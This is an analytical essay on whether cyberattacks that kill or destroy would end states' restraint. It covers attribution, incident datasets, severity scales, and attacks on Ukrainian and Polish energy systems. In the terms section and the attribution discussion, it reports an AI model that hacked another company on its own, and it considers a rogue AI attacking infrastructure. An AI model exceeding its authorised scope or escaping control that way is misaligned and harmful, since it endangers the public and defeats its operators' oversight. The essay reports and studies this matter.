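# Cyberattacks That Kill or Destroy, and Whether They Would End Restraint Between States

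## The question and the terms it needs

Most cyberattacks steal data or take a service offline for a while. But computers also open the breakers in electrical substations, run factory machinery and hold the records doctors need before surgery. An attack on those computers can cut off electricity or wreck a machine, and in principle it can kill people.

The United States and Israel damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant with the malware Stuxnet, Russian cyberattacks cut electricity in Ukraine in winter, and North Korea's WannaCry malware disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The 2020 article *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* lists all three attacks but concludes that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force. Even the most provocative incidents drew mild responses, or perhaps covert ones that the public never learned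 about.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026), an article from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cites a growing body of research finding that cyber operations are far less escalatory than early warnings of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" assumed. In the 2026 Iran conflict, according to OODA Loop's *What Cyber War Looks Like for Nation States in the 21st Century*, cyber operations disrupted Iranian command systems, communications and sensors before the physical attacks began. But the same side carried out both the cyber operations and the physical attacks, so the case provides no evidence of how a victim responds to an intrusion.

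States hit by a cyberattack usually issue a statement, impose sanctions, indict the hackers or hack back on a limited scale. They very rarely use military force. This is the restraint pattern, and the question is whether it would continue after a cyberattack that plainly killed people.

### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that confirmed deaths or large-scale destruction would end the restraint. Researchers call this point a lethality threshold, meaning that the public and its leaders tolerate cyberattacks until one kills people, and then demand military retaliation. There is a decent argument for expecting such a threshold. *The Escalation Inversion* attributes part of the present calm to states seeing cyber operations as temporary, covert and free of casualties. An attack that killed a few hundred people would no longer be free of casualties and would probably be hard to keep covert.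 Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a think tank's guide for people who plan such operations or respond to them, adds a political reason. Officials can play down a quiet intrusion, but they can hardly deny an explosion to the people who saw it, and public fear and press attention then push them to respond, possibly with force.

The rival hypothesis is that governments would still hold back. Its supporters point to a firebreak, a line between kinds of weapon that decision-makers treat as important regardless of how much damage each kind does. For example, leaders would regard the use of a very small nuclear weapon as a different sort of act from a large conventional bombing, even if the bombing killed more people. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found signs of a similar line in American public opinion, with respondents seeing a cyberattack as less serious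 than a physical attack with the same effect.

Continued restraint would also carry a risk. *The Escalation Inversion* warns, based on those same survey results, that if a government is likely to tolerate an intrusion even when it causes death and destruction, a rival in a crisis has a reason to try one.

Both hypotheses fit the record so far. They differ only in what they predict about attacks that kill, and there are almost no confirmed cases of those. Even a hundred more nonlethal intrusions met with sanctions would not show which hypothesis is right.

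Some of the calm may also have little to do with restraint. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, to work around secrecy rules inside their own governments, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. An article in Lawfare likewise attributes the absence of catastrophic attacks to operational and organisational constraints. If that is right, governments have seldom had to make the decision that the two hypotheses are about. Both authors expect AI to loosen these constraints, and Sulmeyer expects the shortage of experts to ease most. The long period without catastrophic attacks would then be a weaker guide to the future than its length suggests.

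### Terms

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also includes failed attempts. A stranger who logs into a water company's network with a stolen password has intruded, even if they only look around and leave. Much espionage works like this, and states mostly put up with it. The trouble starts when an intrusion has a physical effect, which means damage to equipment, loss of a service such as heat or power, or injury or death.

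The most direct way for a cyberattack to have a physical effect is through an industrial control system, meaning the computers that run a physical process. NIST uses the term for both large systems that supervise equipment spread over a wide area and small programmable controllers that run a single local process. One example is the computer that opens and closes the breakers at an electrical substation. Intruders caused blackouts in Ukraine by gaining access to this kind of equipment.

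Dangerous plants also have a safety system, a separate controller that shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. NIST's entry for *safety instrumented system* lists its parts as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements. In a boiler, the sensor reads the pressure, the logic solver detects that it has passed a preset limit, and the final control element, a valve, cuts off the fuel. An intruder who disables this system hurts nobody at that moment, but leaves the plant unable to stop the next fault or attack from causing an explosion. The Triton malware targeted controllers of this type.

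Ransomware can do harm without damaging any machinery. *Ransomware FAQs*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes it as malware that encrypts the files on a device so that the owner cannot use them. The criminals behind it then demand payment to restore access. A hospital that has lost access to its records may send ambulances elsewhere, and a stroke patient could be treated forty minutes later as a result. If the patient dies, someone has to determine whether the delay caused the death.

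Attribution is the judgement of who carried out or ordered an intrusion. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates three answers that people often confuse: a machine, a perpetrator, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's hypothetical example, someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through another hacked computer, which belongs to Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas. The attacker is George, a Chinese citizen working from Greece for a Russian crime group. The group's head recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco facility.

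Investigators might follow technical traces from San Francisco to Arkansas and on to Greece, but the traces will not show who was at the keyboard. To identify that person, they need other sources, such as informants, intercepted messages or the history of the tools George used. Whether Russia is responsible for what George did is partly a legal and political question, so log files alone cannot settle it. That question matters most for retaliation, and answering it wrongly is called misattribution.

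The retaliation threshold is the level of harm, and of confidence about who caused it, at which a government strikes back with force. The two can trade off. A government may not retaliate for three deaths even when it is certain who caused them, but may act on weaker evidence after losing three thousand people. Governments rarely say where their threshold lies, and NATO is deliberately vague about its own. According to *The Lawful Losers*, the alliance accepts that a cyberattack can trigger Article 5, under which an attack on one member is an attack on all, but avoids specifying how bad the attack would have to be. This vagueness keeps adversaries from learning exactly how far they can go, but it also leaves them room to experiment with attacks below the threshold.

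International law has its own threshold, the armed attack. Under the UN Charter, this is a use of force grave enough to permit a state to respond with force in self-defence. Interface notes that a cyber operation that kills may qualify under certain conditions. This legal threshold differs from the retaliation threshold because a government can have the right to use force and decide against it, or use force on doubtful legal grounds.

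Finally, a rogue AI is an AI system that pursues actions its developers and operators did not intend and do not control. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its own models, trained to find digital vulnerabilities, had hacked another company on its own, according to AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves the related term "loss of control" for a hypothetical state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome. An AI that escapes its limits for an afternoon before engineers switch it off would not meet that definition, but it would still be rogue and could open many circuit breakers in that time.

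### The chain from intrusion to retaliation

Six things have to happen before a lethal intrusion leads to war:

1. The intrusion has a physical effect.
2. People die as a result.
3. Somebody notices the deaths.
4. Investigators link the deaths to the intrusion.
5. The victim's government blames a state.
6. That government chooses force.

The probability that an intrusion leads to war is the product of six conditional probabilities, one for each step given that the earlier steps have happened. If each were one half, one intrusion in 64 would end in war; if each were nine in ten, slightly over half would. Nobody has measured the real values, and they are surely correlated. An attack that kills five hundred people in one night is easier to notice, easier to trace and harder to leave unanswered than one whose victims die one at a time over a month. The two hypotheses concern only the sixth step,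 not the overall probability of war. A government might be almost certain to retaliate for proven killings by a known enemy, yet war over a cyberattack could remain very unlikely because the earlier steps often fail.

The evidence for the first two steps consists mainly of case reports, in which engineers and investigators reconstruct what the intruder did, what broke and who was nearby. Timing and place matter a great deal. Interface gives the example of a temporary power cut, which Rome could manage on a mild autumn afternoon but which would be far more dangerous in Kyiv in freezing weather or in Manila during a heatwave.

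Steps three and four are harder than they look, because someone in an unheated flat may die days after the attack, and of a heart condition they already had. The same guide warns that such deaths can involve several interdependent systems and be hard to trace. Researchers therefore use mortality studies to estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would have expected without the attack. Suppose a city normally records 100 deaths in a January week and records 112 in the week its heating fails. The excess is 12, but no one can identify which 12 people died because of the failure. A weekly count that averages 100 also varies by about 10 in either direction through chance alone, so 112 is barely unusual. An attack could therefore kill a dozen people without showing up clearly even in good statistics. A government seems unlikely to go to war over deaths of that sort.

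The fifth step depends on politics as well as forensics, since a government may know who attacked it and prefer not to say. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the victims of cyberattacks in recent wars mostly kept quiet, even though Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Iran could all identify their attackers. That is suggestive, but these countries were already at war and had little to gain from another accusation. A government at peace would find it much harder to stay silent if it had deaths to explain and reporters were asking who was responsible.

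No clear case of the sixth step exists, so the evidence on it is indirect. In survey experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of an invented attack, such as one with deaths and one without. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute any reliable difference in support for retaliation to the deaths. But the respondents are usually ordinary citizens, who do not give the orders. Crisis games can include officials, but only a few at a time and with nothing real at stake. Legal statements show what governments claim a right to do. Past crises in which other kinds of incidents killed people show leaders making real decisions about how to respond, but the weapons involved left much less doubt about what had happened.

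Whether a cyberattack that kills or destroys would end restraint between states may depend on when it happens. *The Escalation Inversion* argues that cyber operations ease tension when relations are fairly calm but raise it in an acute crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike first. Attacks with the same death toll could therefore lead to sanctions in a calm period and missile strikes in a crisis.

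A rogue AI changes the question at both ends of the chain. The fifth step requires only that a government blame a state, even wrongly, so it could blame one for a rogue AI's attack. In Lin's terms, there would be machines to find, perhaps in a rival's data centres, but no person like George, and the state that seemed ultimately responsible would have ordered nothing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts responded to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said that if China was behind the attack, it was an act of war and called for an assertive response. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, before the AI spread. They did not think they could do both. A rogue AI could also change the early steps. According to Interface,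 human operators weigh the political consequences of an attack and the risk of retaliation. That caution may be one reason so few people have died, and an AI with no country to protect might not share it.

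## What incident records show, and why states may have held back

The evidence for the restraint pattern comes largely from datasets that researchers compile from public reports of cyberattacks. The best known is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen maintain with several colleagues. Each entry covers one pair of rival states, or dyad, such as Iran and Saudi Arabia, so Stuxnet appears twice, once for the United States against Iran and once for Israel against Iran.

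The compilers announced version 2.0 of the dataset in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. This version covers 2000 to 2020 and contains 433 incidents. Each incident is a whole operation, which may include many separate attacks. The compilers leave out criminals and other attackers with no state behind them. Espionage makes up 61% of the incidents. Another 28% are simple disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding, and 10.7% are degradations, which aim to damage or destroy the target's systems.

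### A severity scale with an empty top

The compilers score each incident from one to ten. Herrmann (2023) describes the middle of the scale in *The Dynamics of Restraint*, a master's thesis that reanalyses the dataset, and Valeriano and Jensen describe the top in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute.

| Level | What the incident involves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Probing a network or monitoring its traffic |
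| 2 | Harassment, propaganda, denial of service |
| 3 | Theft of specific critical information |
| 4 | Widespread intrusion into government, military, economic or critical private networks |
| 5 | Damage from which the network can recover (NotPetya, the Kyiv blackouts) |
| 6 | Widespread destruction in one or more critical networks (Stuxnet, the 2012 Shamoon attack on Saudi Aramco) |
| 7 to 10 | Sustained national-level damage and death, up to "massive death" at level ten |

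The dataset has 115 incidents at level four. Herrmann lists 18 at level five and another five at level six, together about 5% of the total. None is above level six, so no recorded incident in 21 years reached the levels that involve death.

The scale is better at ranking damage to networks than harm to people. Shamoon erased the data on three quarters of Saudi Aramco's computers, but the company said its oil production was unaffected. Shamoon still scores higher than malware that left people in Kyiv without electricity. The order would probably be reversed if the scale ranked attacks by how likely they are to make the public demand retaliation.

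The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, has a larger and more recent collection. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Its criteria are broader than those of the dyadic dataset. It includes attacks on political targets, attacks with a political motive and attacks that become a political issue. Since February 2023, it has also included every incident against critical infrastructure, whoever was behind it.

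The project's codebook, EuRepoC (2023), sets out an intensity score with a maximum of 15. Coders give an incident up to two points each for data theft, disruption, hijacking of systems, the geographical spread of physical effects and their duration. They then multiply the sum by 1.5 if the attack caused widespread disruption to services that a society depends on. Suppose intruders take over a country's grid controls and black out the whole country for two days, without stealing anything. The attack would score eight points, or 12 after the multiplication, regardless of how many people died.

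Coders record casualties separately, in four categories: none, injuries only, fewer than 25 deaths, and 25 or more deaths. An attack that killed 30 people would get the same code as one that killed 3,000. The code for no casualties refers to casualties "as a direct result" of the incident, so excess deaths would be hard to record.

The top of this scale also has few entries, at least in Europe. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) counted 179 operations against targets in the European Union in 2025. Only 11 reached an intensity of five or six, the highest levels recorded that year, compared with 18 of 211 in 2024. Norway is not an EU member, so the count omits an attack there in April 2025, when hackers linked to Russia opened the floodgates of a hydropower dam and released water for several hours, though nobody was hurt.

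### How victims responded

The Cato Institute paper used an earlier version of the dyadic dataset, which covered 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. In 89 cases, or about a third, the victim responded with a cyber operation within a year. Of those responses, 54 were low-level, such as defacing a website. Most of the other 35 were American operations against Russian or Chinese hackers who had repeatedly broken into US networks. Responses tended to match the original attack in severity, and none scored above six.

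These figures cover only responses by cyber means, not sanctions, indictments or airstrikes. The claim that no state has answered another's cyberattack with armed force comes from case histories, such as those Jason Healey and Robert Jervis reviewed in *The Escalation Inversion*. Even attacks near the top of the scale fit that claim. According to Herrmann, Saudi Arabia did little more in response to Shamoon and its successors than publicly blame Iran and call for stronger defences. The Modern War Institute reports that Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 after destructive Iranian cyber operations in 2022, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

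EuRepoC's coders track responses outside cyberspace, using a list of possible responses that runs from protest notes to self-defence under the UN Charter. In *2024 Cyber Activity Balance*, Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp compared how often incidents of different intensity drew a political response for EU countries, mostly a statement or other diplomatic step. Between 2022 and 2024, the rate was 19.4% at intensity one and 25.5% at intensity two. It fell in the middle of the scale and reached 33.3% at intensity six, where there were few incidents.

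Bund and colleagues attribute the high response rate for the least damaging attacks to visibility. When attackers knock a ministry's website offline, everyone can see it, and officials speak up to reassure the public even if the site is back within the hour. Deaths are also very visible, so they might draw a response for that reason as well as for the harm itself, though a press statement is a much milder response than an airstrike.

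Stronger responses seem to need firmer attribution. Over a quarter of the political responses that Bund and colleagues tracked came before anyone had publicly established who was responsible, but all four packages of cyber sanctions that the EU had adopted by 2024 followed public attributions by governments. This process can take years. Russian military intelligence broke into three Estonian ministries in November 2020, Estonia did not publicly blame it until September 2024, and EU sanctions followed in January 2025. After an attack that killed several hundred of its citizens, a government would be under pressure to decide within days, when its evidence would be weakest.

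### What the counts cannot show

Researchers can count only what becomes public. Valeriano and Jensen accept that there are surely many other operations for every one they know about. Responses can be secret too. Healey and Jervis cite press reports that President Trump gave the CIA more freedom in 2018 to carry out cyberattacks on Iranian infrastructure. A later Iranian attack might have been a reprisal for a secret CIA attack, but an outside researcher would have recorded it as unprovoked. Even inside governments, very few people know both what their country is doing to others and what others are doing to it.

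Secrecy is less of a problem when counting armed retaliation, since a missile strike is hard to hide, though its motive may not be. The small number of severe cases is a bigger problem. If each of the 23 incidents at levels five and six had independently had a 12% chance of provoking military force, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them did. The absence of armed retaliation is therefore compatible with a risk of roughly one in eight for each destructive attack. Several of the 23 incidents belong to the same campaigns, so they provide even less evidence than their number suggests.

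The dataset contains no lethal attacks, so it provides no estimate of the response to them. A flat response up to level six would be consistent with the response either increasing sharply at the first death or staying flat.

Attackers also choose which operations to launch. If every government were convinced that a lethal cyberattack would provoke a missile strike, none would order one, and the records would contain neither lethal attacks nor military retaliation. The records would look the same if victims would have tolerated deaths but attackers saw no use in causing them. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the lack of escalation in the records whether a lethal cyberattack would lead to military retaliation.

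Researchers also define escalation somewhat loosely. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) points out that studies rarely measure it by transparent rules and often use the number or severity of incidents as a stand-in. A year with many severe attacks and no retaliation would count as escalation in one study and restraint in another.

### Why states may have held back

With so little data on severe attacks, expectations about deadly ones depend largely on why states have held back so far. The attacks may have been too weak to justify force. Erica Lonergan, then writing as Erica Borghard, and Shawn Lonergan made a version of this argument, calling cyber capabilities "imperfect tools of escalation". *The Escalation Inversion* summarises their reasons. A state may not have the right capability ready when a crisis arrives. The effects are uncertain and often limited. Using a capability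 reveals the vulnerability it depends on, so the victim can close it. The victim also has few suitable military responses, since it is hard to choose what to strike in response to the erasure of ten thousand hard drives.

On this view, deaths would change a great deal, because an attack that killed two hundred people would no longer have limited effects. A proportionate response would also be easier to find, since governments have plenty of experience with bombings on that scale. Some of the Lonergans' other points would still hold. The victim state might have no cyber operation ready for a reprisal and would then have to choose between waiting and using conventional weapons. With a large death toll, waiting would be the harder choice to defend.

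The firebreak explanation predicts a smaller change. If leaders draw such a line, a lethal intrusion should bring a milder response than a bombing with the same toll. Deaths could still raise the demand for force, but from a lower starting point. The political scientist Joshua Rovner offers a related explanation, that states see cyber competition mainly as a contest between intelligence services, with different rules from a military one. That would explain much of the tolerance for stolen files, but it seems less likely that states would tolerate an attack that killed a few hundred people for the same reason.

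Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, whose work influenced US cyber strategy, think that rivals have tacitly agreed on limits without a treaty. Each side learns through repeated contact what the other will accept, and both design their operations to stay below what international law would treat as an armed attack. A lethal attack would break such an agreement. The victim would then have a reason to punish even a small number of deaths, because the attacker would otherwise conclude that the limit had changed. But if the attacker could show that the deaths were an accident and promise to restrain its hackers, the two sides might restore the limit without fighting.

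The explanations so far concern victims, but the restraint may come from attackers. In 2014 Valeriano and Maness argued, as Herrmann recounts, that states avoid severe cyberattacks because they fear retaliation, collateral damage and open combat. In a later Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen put more weight on effectiveness, arguing that states rarely try aggressive tactics because those tactics do not work. Only 11 of the 272 operations appeared to produce even a temporary political concession, and in each of those the attacker was also applying other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

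Herrmann also explains states' restraint more by what cyber operations are useful for than by fear of retaliation. In her view, cyber operations are best at controlling information and disrupting networks, so states mostly use them for that. She doubts that states would fear retaliation that has never happened. This is not a strong objection, because if the threat of retaliation had deterred every such attack, there would have been nothing to retaliate against.

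Why attackers have avoided killing matters for predicting how states would respond to deaths. If attackers feared retaliation, then governments that study their rivals closely believe that deaths would provoke a military response, and their belief is some evidence that they are right. If attackers merely had no use for killing, their restraint is not evidence of how victims would react. In both cases, restraint depends on who is attacking. A government that expects to be overthrown within the month has less to fear from retaliation, and a rogue AI may not be seeking political concessions.

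### Relief in calm times and pressure in crises

Healey and Jervis doubt that any of these explanations holds both in calm times and in crises. They describe a calming effect called pressure release, in which cyber operations give leaders a nonlethal way to act. In June 2019, Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute because they might have caused about 150 casualties, and instead approved a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond violently. Valeriano and Jensen describe a similar substitution after a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane. A wave of traffic hit the websites of Turkish banks and government bodies, but Russia did not fire missiles at Turkish bases.

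These cases suggest that the relief, which is the main advantage of the cyber option in such situations, depends on nobody dying. A cyber operation expected to kill 150 Iranians would have had the same drawback as the airstrikes that Trump rejected.

In an acute crisis, a state that expects war soon is tempted to use a cyber capability before the victim fixes the vulnerability it relies on, which could happen at any time. Healey and Jervis cite James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, who calls the incentives to open a military conflict with a significant attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous". The victim is more likely to read any intrusion as the start of an invasion. States would also care less about the drawbacks that the Lonergans describe. A state that was saving a vulnerability for a war loses little by revealing it when that war is about to begin.

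The theory's claims about calm periods have much better evidence than its claims about crises. Most of the recorded incidents took place when major powers were avoiding armed conflict with one another, and Healey and Jervis suggest that cyber restraint may simply reflect the general peace after 1991. Their claims about crises rest mainly on reasoning and Cold War analogies. The theory is also hard to refute. In summer 2019, tensions were so high that jets were preparing to strike, yet the cyber operation seems to have calmed things down. Healey and Jervis can account for this because they expect relief whenever both sides strongly want to limit the conflict. But it is hard to know beforehand whether both sides do, and deaths might change their minds.

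### More harm, but still no military response

Cyberattacks have become more harmful while responses have stayed mild, and any explanation has to account for both. In Herrmann's count, four incidents reached level five or six between 2000 and 2011, and 19 between 2012 and 2020. The average severity also rose, peaking at 3.6 in 2019. Healey and Jervis see the same trend in the growth of the organisations involved. The central US military force for cyber operations grew from about 25 people in 1998 to over 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018.

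Severe attacks have increased in absolute terms, but this does not show that the typical operation has become much more dangerous. The total number of incidents tripled between Herrmann's two periods, so the share at levels five and six rose only from about 4% to 6%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Better reporting may also explain part of the growth. The newer European figures are mixed. Worldwide, the average intensity in the last quarter of 2025 was 3.13, slightly above the historical average of 2.94, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing Q4 2025*. For EU targets, Bendiek and colleagues found that average intensity fell from 2.8 in 2024 to 2.6 in 2025. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, also warn that the number of recorded operations rose partly because the project widened its inclusion rules in 2023.

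NotPetya is the strongest single case against the view that enough damage will bring a military response. In June 2017 hackers from Russian military intelligence released the malware in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. It is widely regarded as the costliest cyberattack in history. The United States and several allies publicly blamed Russia the following February, and Washington added sanctions and later criminal charges, but nobody responded with military force. The attack scores a five in the dyadic dataset, where its entry covers only Russia and Ukraine, although businesses elsewhere bore much of the loss.

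NotPetya refutes the idea that cyberattacks have been too weak to merit force, if "too weak" means that they caused too little financial damage. The idea could still be right, but only if governments use force in response to deaths and wrecked buildings but not to ruined computers and lost revenue. That version is close to the lethality threshold, and NotPetya cannot test it because the attack caused no confirmed deaths. NotPetya is also consistent with the firebreak explanation, which predicts mild responses to costly cyberattacks. The lethality threshold predicts the same thing, so NotPetya is little reason to prefer the firebreak explanation.

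The records support the idea of tacit limits less well. In 2014 Valeriano and Maness thought states were unlikely to attack power networks or other critical infrastructure, but Herrmann lists such attacks from the following years. If states had tacitly agreed to spare critical infrastructure, attackers broke that agreement repeatedly and faced few consequences. The real limit may be higher, at the first death. Or it may shift each time an attacker crosses it. In that case, a first attack that killed three people in a remote town might also end in sanctions, and the next attacker could go a little further.

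It also matters who the victims were. Ukraine suffered the most direct attack, but it was already fighting Russian-backed forces and could hardly have threatened Russia with a larger war. In the countries with the military power to retaliate, the harm was mainly financial losses to companies. No one has yet seen how a strong state would react to a cyberattack that did severe physical harm on its own territory.

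NotPetya is the incident that fits least well with the view that attackers deliberately avoid killing people. The malware spread by itself, so the hackers could not have known every organisation it would reach or what those organisations' computers were doing at the time. They may well not have wanted to kill anyone, but a state can take large risks of causing deaths without ordering them. The absence of confirmed deaths in 2017 was probably partly luck.

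## Attacks on electricity and heating

Cutting off power or heat in winter is probably the simplest way for a hacker to endanger many people at once. Cyberattacks have caused several outages in Ukraine, and in December 2025 they damaged equipment at energy sites across Poland. No public investigation has linked a death to any of these attacks.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to parts of Ukraine by opening circuit breakers, the large switches that connect customers to the grid. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's team for industrial control systems, the intruders worked remotely and used legitimate login credentials. This meant they could give the breakers the same commands as the power companies' staff.

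One company, Kyivoblenergo, first reported that about 80,000 customers had lost power. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, put the eventual total at about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies. The attacks on the three companies came within half an hour of one another.

The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. CyOTE (2025), a case study from the Idaho National Laboratory, describes how they interfered with the backup power supply of a telephone exchange that served the companies, which made it hard for responders to talk to one another. The intruders also ruined the converters that link substation equipment to the control network. Staff took the control computers offline and sent engineers to the substations to operate the equipment by hand. Power returned within six hours, and the grid itself suffered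 little damage.

The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), at George Mason University, considered the outage's overall impact relatively low. Ukraine had more than 40 million people, and the outage lasted less than ten hours. A customer can be a whole household, so more than 225,000 people probably lost power, but few can have been in serious danger after a few hours. If the outage contributed to a handful of deaths, they would be very hard to find in mortality statistics.

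Less than three weeks after the blackout, Insurance Journal (2016) reported that Ukraine's security service had blamed Russia and that the American firm iSight Partners had blamed a Russian hacking group called Sandworm. The Slovak security company ESET notes that analysts commonly identify Sandworm with Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Sandworm later released NotPetya. US officials helped analyse the blackout, but the Justice Department did not publish its indictment of six alleged Sandworm hackers until October 2020, almost five years after the attack.

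### Ukraine, December 2016

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation near Kyiv and the area it served lost power. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to *CRASHOVERRIDE* (Slowik, 2018). The outage was shorter than the one a year earlier, and nobody is known to have died in either.

The method was more worrying than the result, because the malware, which ESET named Industroyer and others call CRASHOVERRIDE, could communicate directly with power equipment through industrial control protocols. The attackers therefore no longer needed a person to operate each breaker through the victim's own screens. Such malware could in principle hit many substations at once, if the substations used the same protocols. Slowik describes it as designed to disrupt the grid and impede its recovery.

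Dragos, an American industrial security company, later found that the malware also targeted protective relays. These devices measure the current and voltage on a line and open a breaker when they detect a fault, such as a short circuit caused by a fallen tree.

Suppose an attacker opens the breakers at a substation and also disables its relays. The operators see an outage and respond as their colleagues did in 2015, by closing the breakers by hand as fast as they can. If the line has a fault, or far too much current flows when the power returns, no relay will disconnect the line. Transformers and lines could then overheat or suffer other damage. A large transformer can take many months to replace, so by rushing to restore power, the operators could turn an hour-long outage into a much longer one.

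None of this happened in 2016, because that part of the attack failed. The finding is therefore inferred from the malware's design and shows at most what the attackers were trying to do. But hackers can damage power equipment. In 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator in a simulated cyberattack known as the Aurora experiment.

ESET attributes the 2016 attack to Sandworm as well. As in 2015, the response consisted of investigation, public blame and, eventually, criminal charges.

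### Ukraine since the 2022 invasion

Sandworm tried again in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, using a new version of the malware called Industroyer2 against an energy company. Ukraine's computer emergency response team stopped the attack. In October 2022 hackers caused a power outage while Russian missiles were striking Ukrainian infrastructure. In January 2024 a cyberattack left apartment buildings in the city of Lviv without heating. Nobody has publicly confirmed a death from either the outage or the loss of heating.

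Even a confirmed death would reveal little about what would trigger retaliation in peacetime. Ukraine was already using all the force it could against Russia, so it did not have to decide whether to start. Investigators would also have trouble separating the victims of an intrusion from those of a missile that hit a power station the same morning. A public that has lived through months of bombing may not see a loss of heating as a new kind of attack.

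Section two left open whether attackers avoid killing because they fear retaliation or because cyber operations are poorly suited to it. The war in Ukraine supports the second explanation. Russia had little reason to fear that a deadly intrusion would start a war with Ukraine, since it was already fighting one, and it kept launching destructive cyberattacks. ESET investigated more than ten destructive malware incidents in 2025 that it attributes to Sandworm, almost all of them in Ukraine. If cyberattacks were an easy way to kill large numbers of people, some of these operations should probably have done so. However, Russia may also have had no need to develop deadlier cyberattacks because it had plenty of missiles.

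### Poland, 29 December 2025

Poland is a more useful case because it was at peace and belongs to NATO. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant, which generates electricity and pipes heat to the homes of almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to deliberate arson.

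At the wind and solar farms, the hackers entered through internet-facing devices that required only a password. They then went after the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and command each site remotely. Many of these controllers still had their default passwords. The hackers made some restart endlessly by installing corrupted firmware, the basic software that runs a device, and deleted every file on others. They also reset the devices that link older equipment to the network and gave them new passwords and unreachable addresses to delay repairs.

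The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and solar panels went on producing electricity. The hackers had enough access to have interrupted production, but CERT Polska found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. In two cases the hackers also disabled protective relays by deleting essential files, which recalls the 2016 malware, but this caused no physical damage to the grid.

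The attack on the large heat and power plant took much longer to prepare. Intruders were in its network by spring 2025, stole passwords and took a particular interest in the computers that supervised industrial equipment. On 29 December they tried to spread a wiper, malware that destroys data, through the network. Security software had planted decoy files and raised an alarm when the wiper began to change them. The wiper was already running on more than 100 machines, but the software stopped it. The intruders tried a slightly altered version later that day, but it also failed, and customers did not lose heating.

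Polish politicians gave different accounts of how close the country came to a serious outage. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the attacks could not have caused a total blackout, but would have cut off electricity to 500,000 people if they had succeeded, according to Insurance Journal's *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties* (2026). He also said that the transmission networks had never been under threat, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). But his deputy Krzysztof Gawkowski said that the country had come very close to a blackout and compared the attack to "digital tanks", as The Moscow Times (2026) reported.

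The technical findings fit Tusk's calmer account better. Losing the wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the grid, and CERT Polska's figure of almost half a million customers refers to heat, not electricity. ESET found that the wiper samples attacked ordinary office computers and could not control industrial equipment, though the hackers may have had other tools. Wiping those computers would have made the plant harder to run but might not have stopped the heat straight away.

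### A second plant, mistaken for an accident

The attack that came closest to cutting off heat was on a smaller plant serving about 50,000 residents. This time the hackers reached the controllers that ran the physical process. The Polish government had mentioned two heat and power plants in January 2026, but the details came out only in August, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

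The hackers came in through a wind farm. From there they used a cellular router to enter a private mobile network that connected the electricity distributor to its sites. Companies tend to trust such networks because they are separate from the public internet. This one allowed any connected device to contact any other, including a heat plant controller that still had its default password. The hackers explored the plant's systems for a week, including on Christmas Day.

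At about seven in the morning on 29 December, the plant's steam turbine and its water treatment system shut down. Staff found that someone had switched the Siemens controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. At about 7:30, while the hackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading the control programs from backups. The plant was shut down only briefly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

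The plant's staff did not realise they had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the staff attributed the shutdown to a contractor's mistake and reported it for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated anyway, taking more than three months to find out what had happened.

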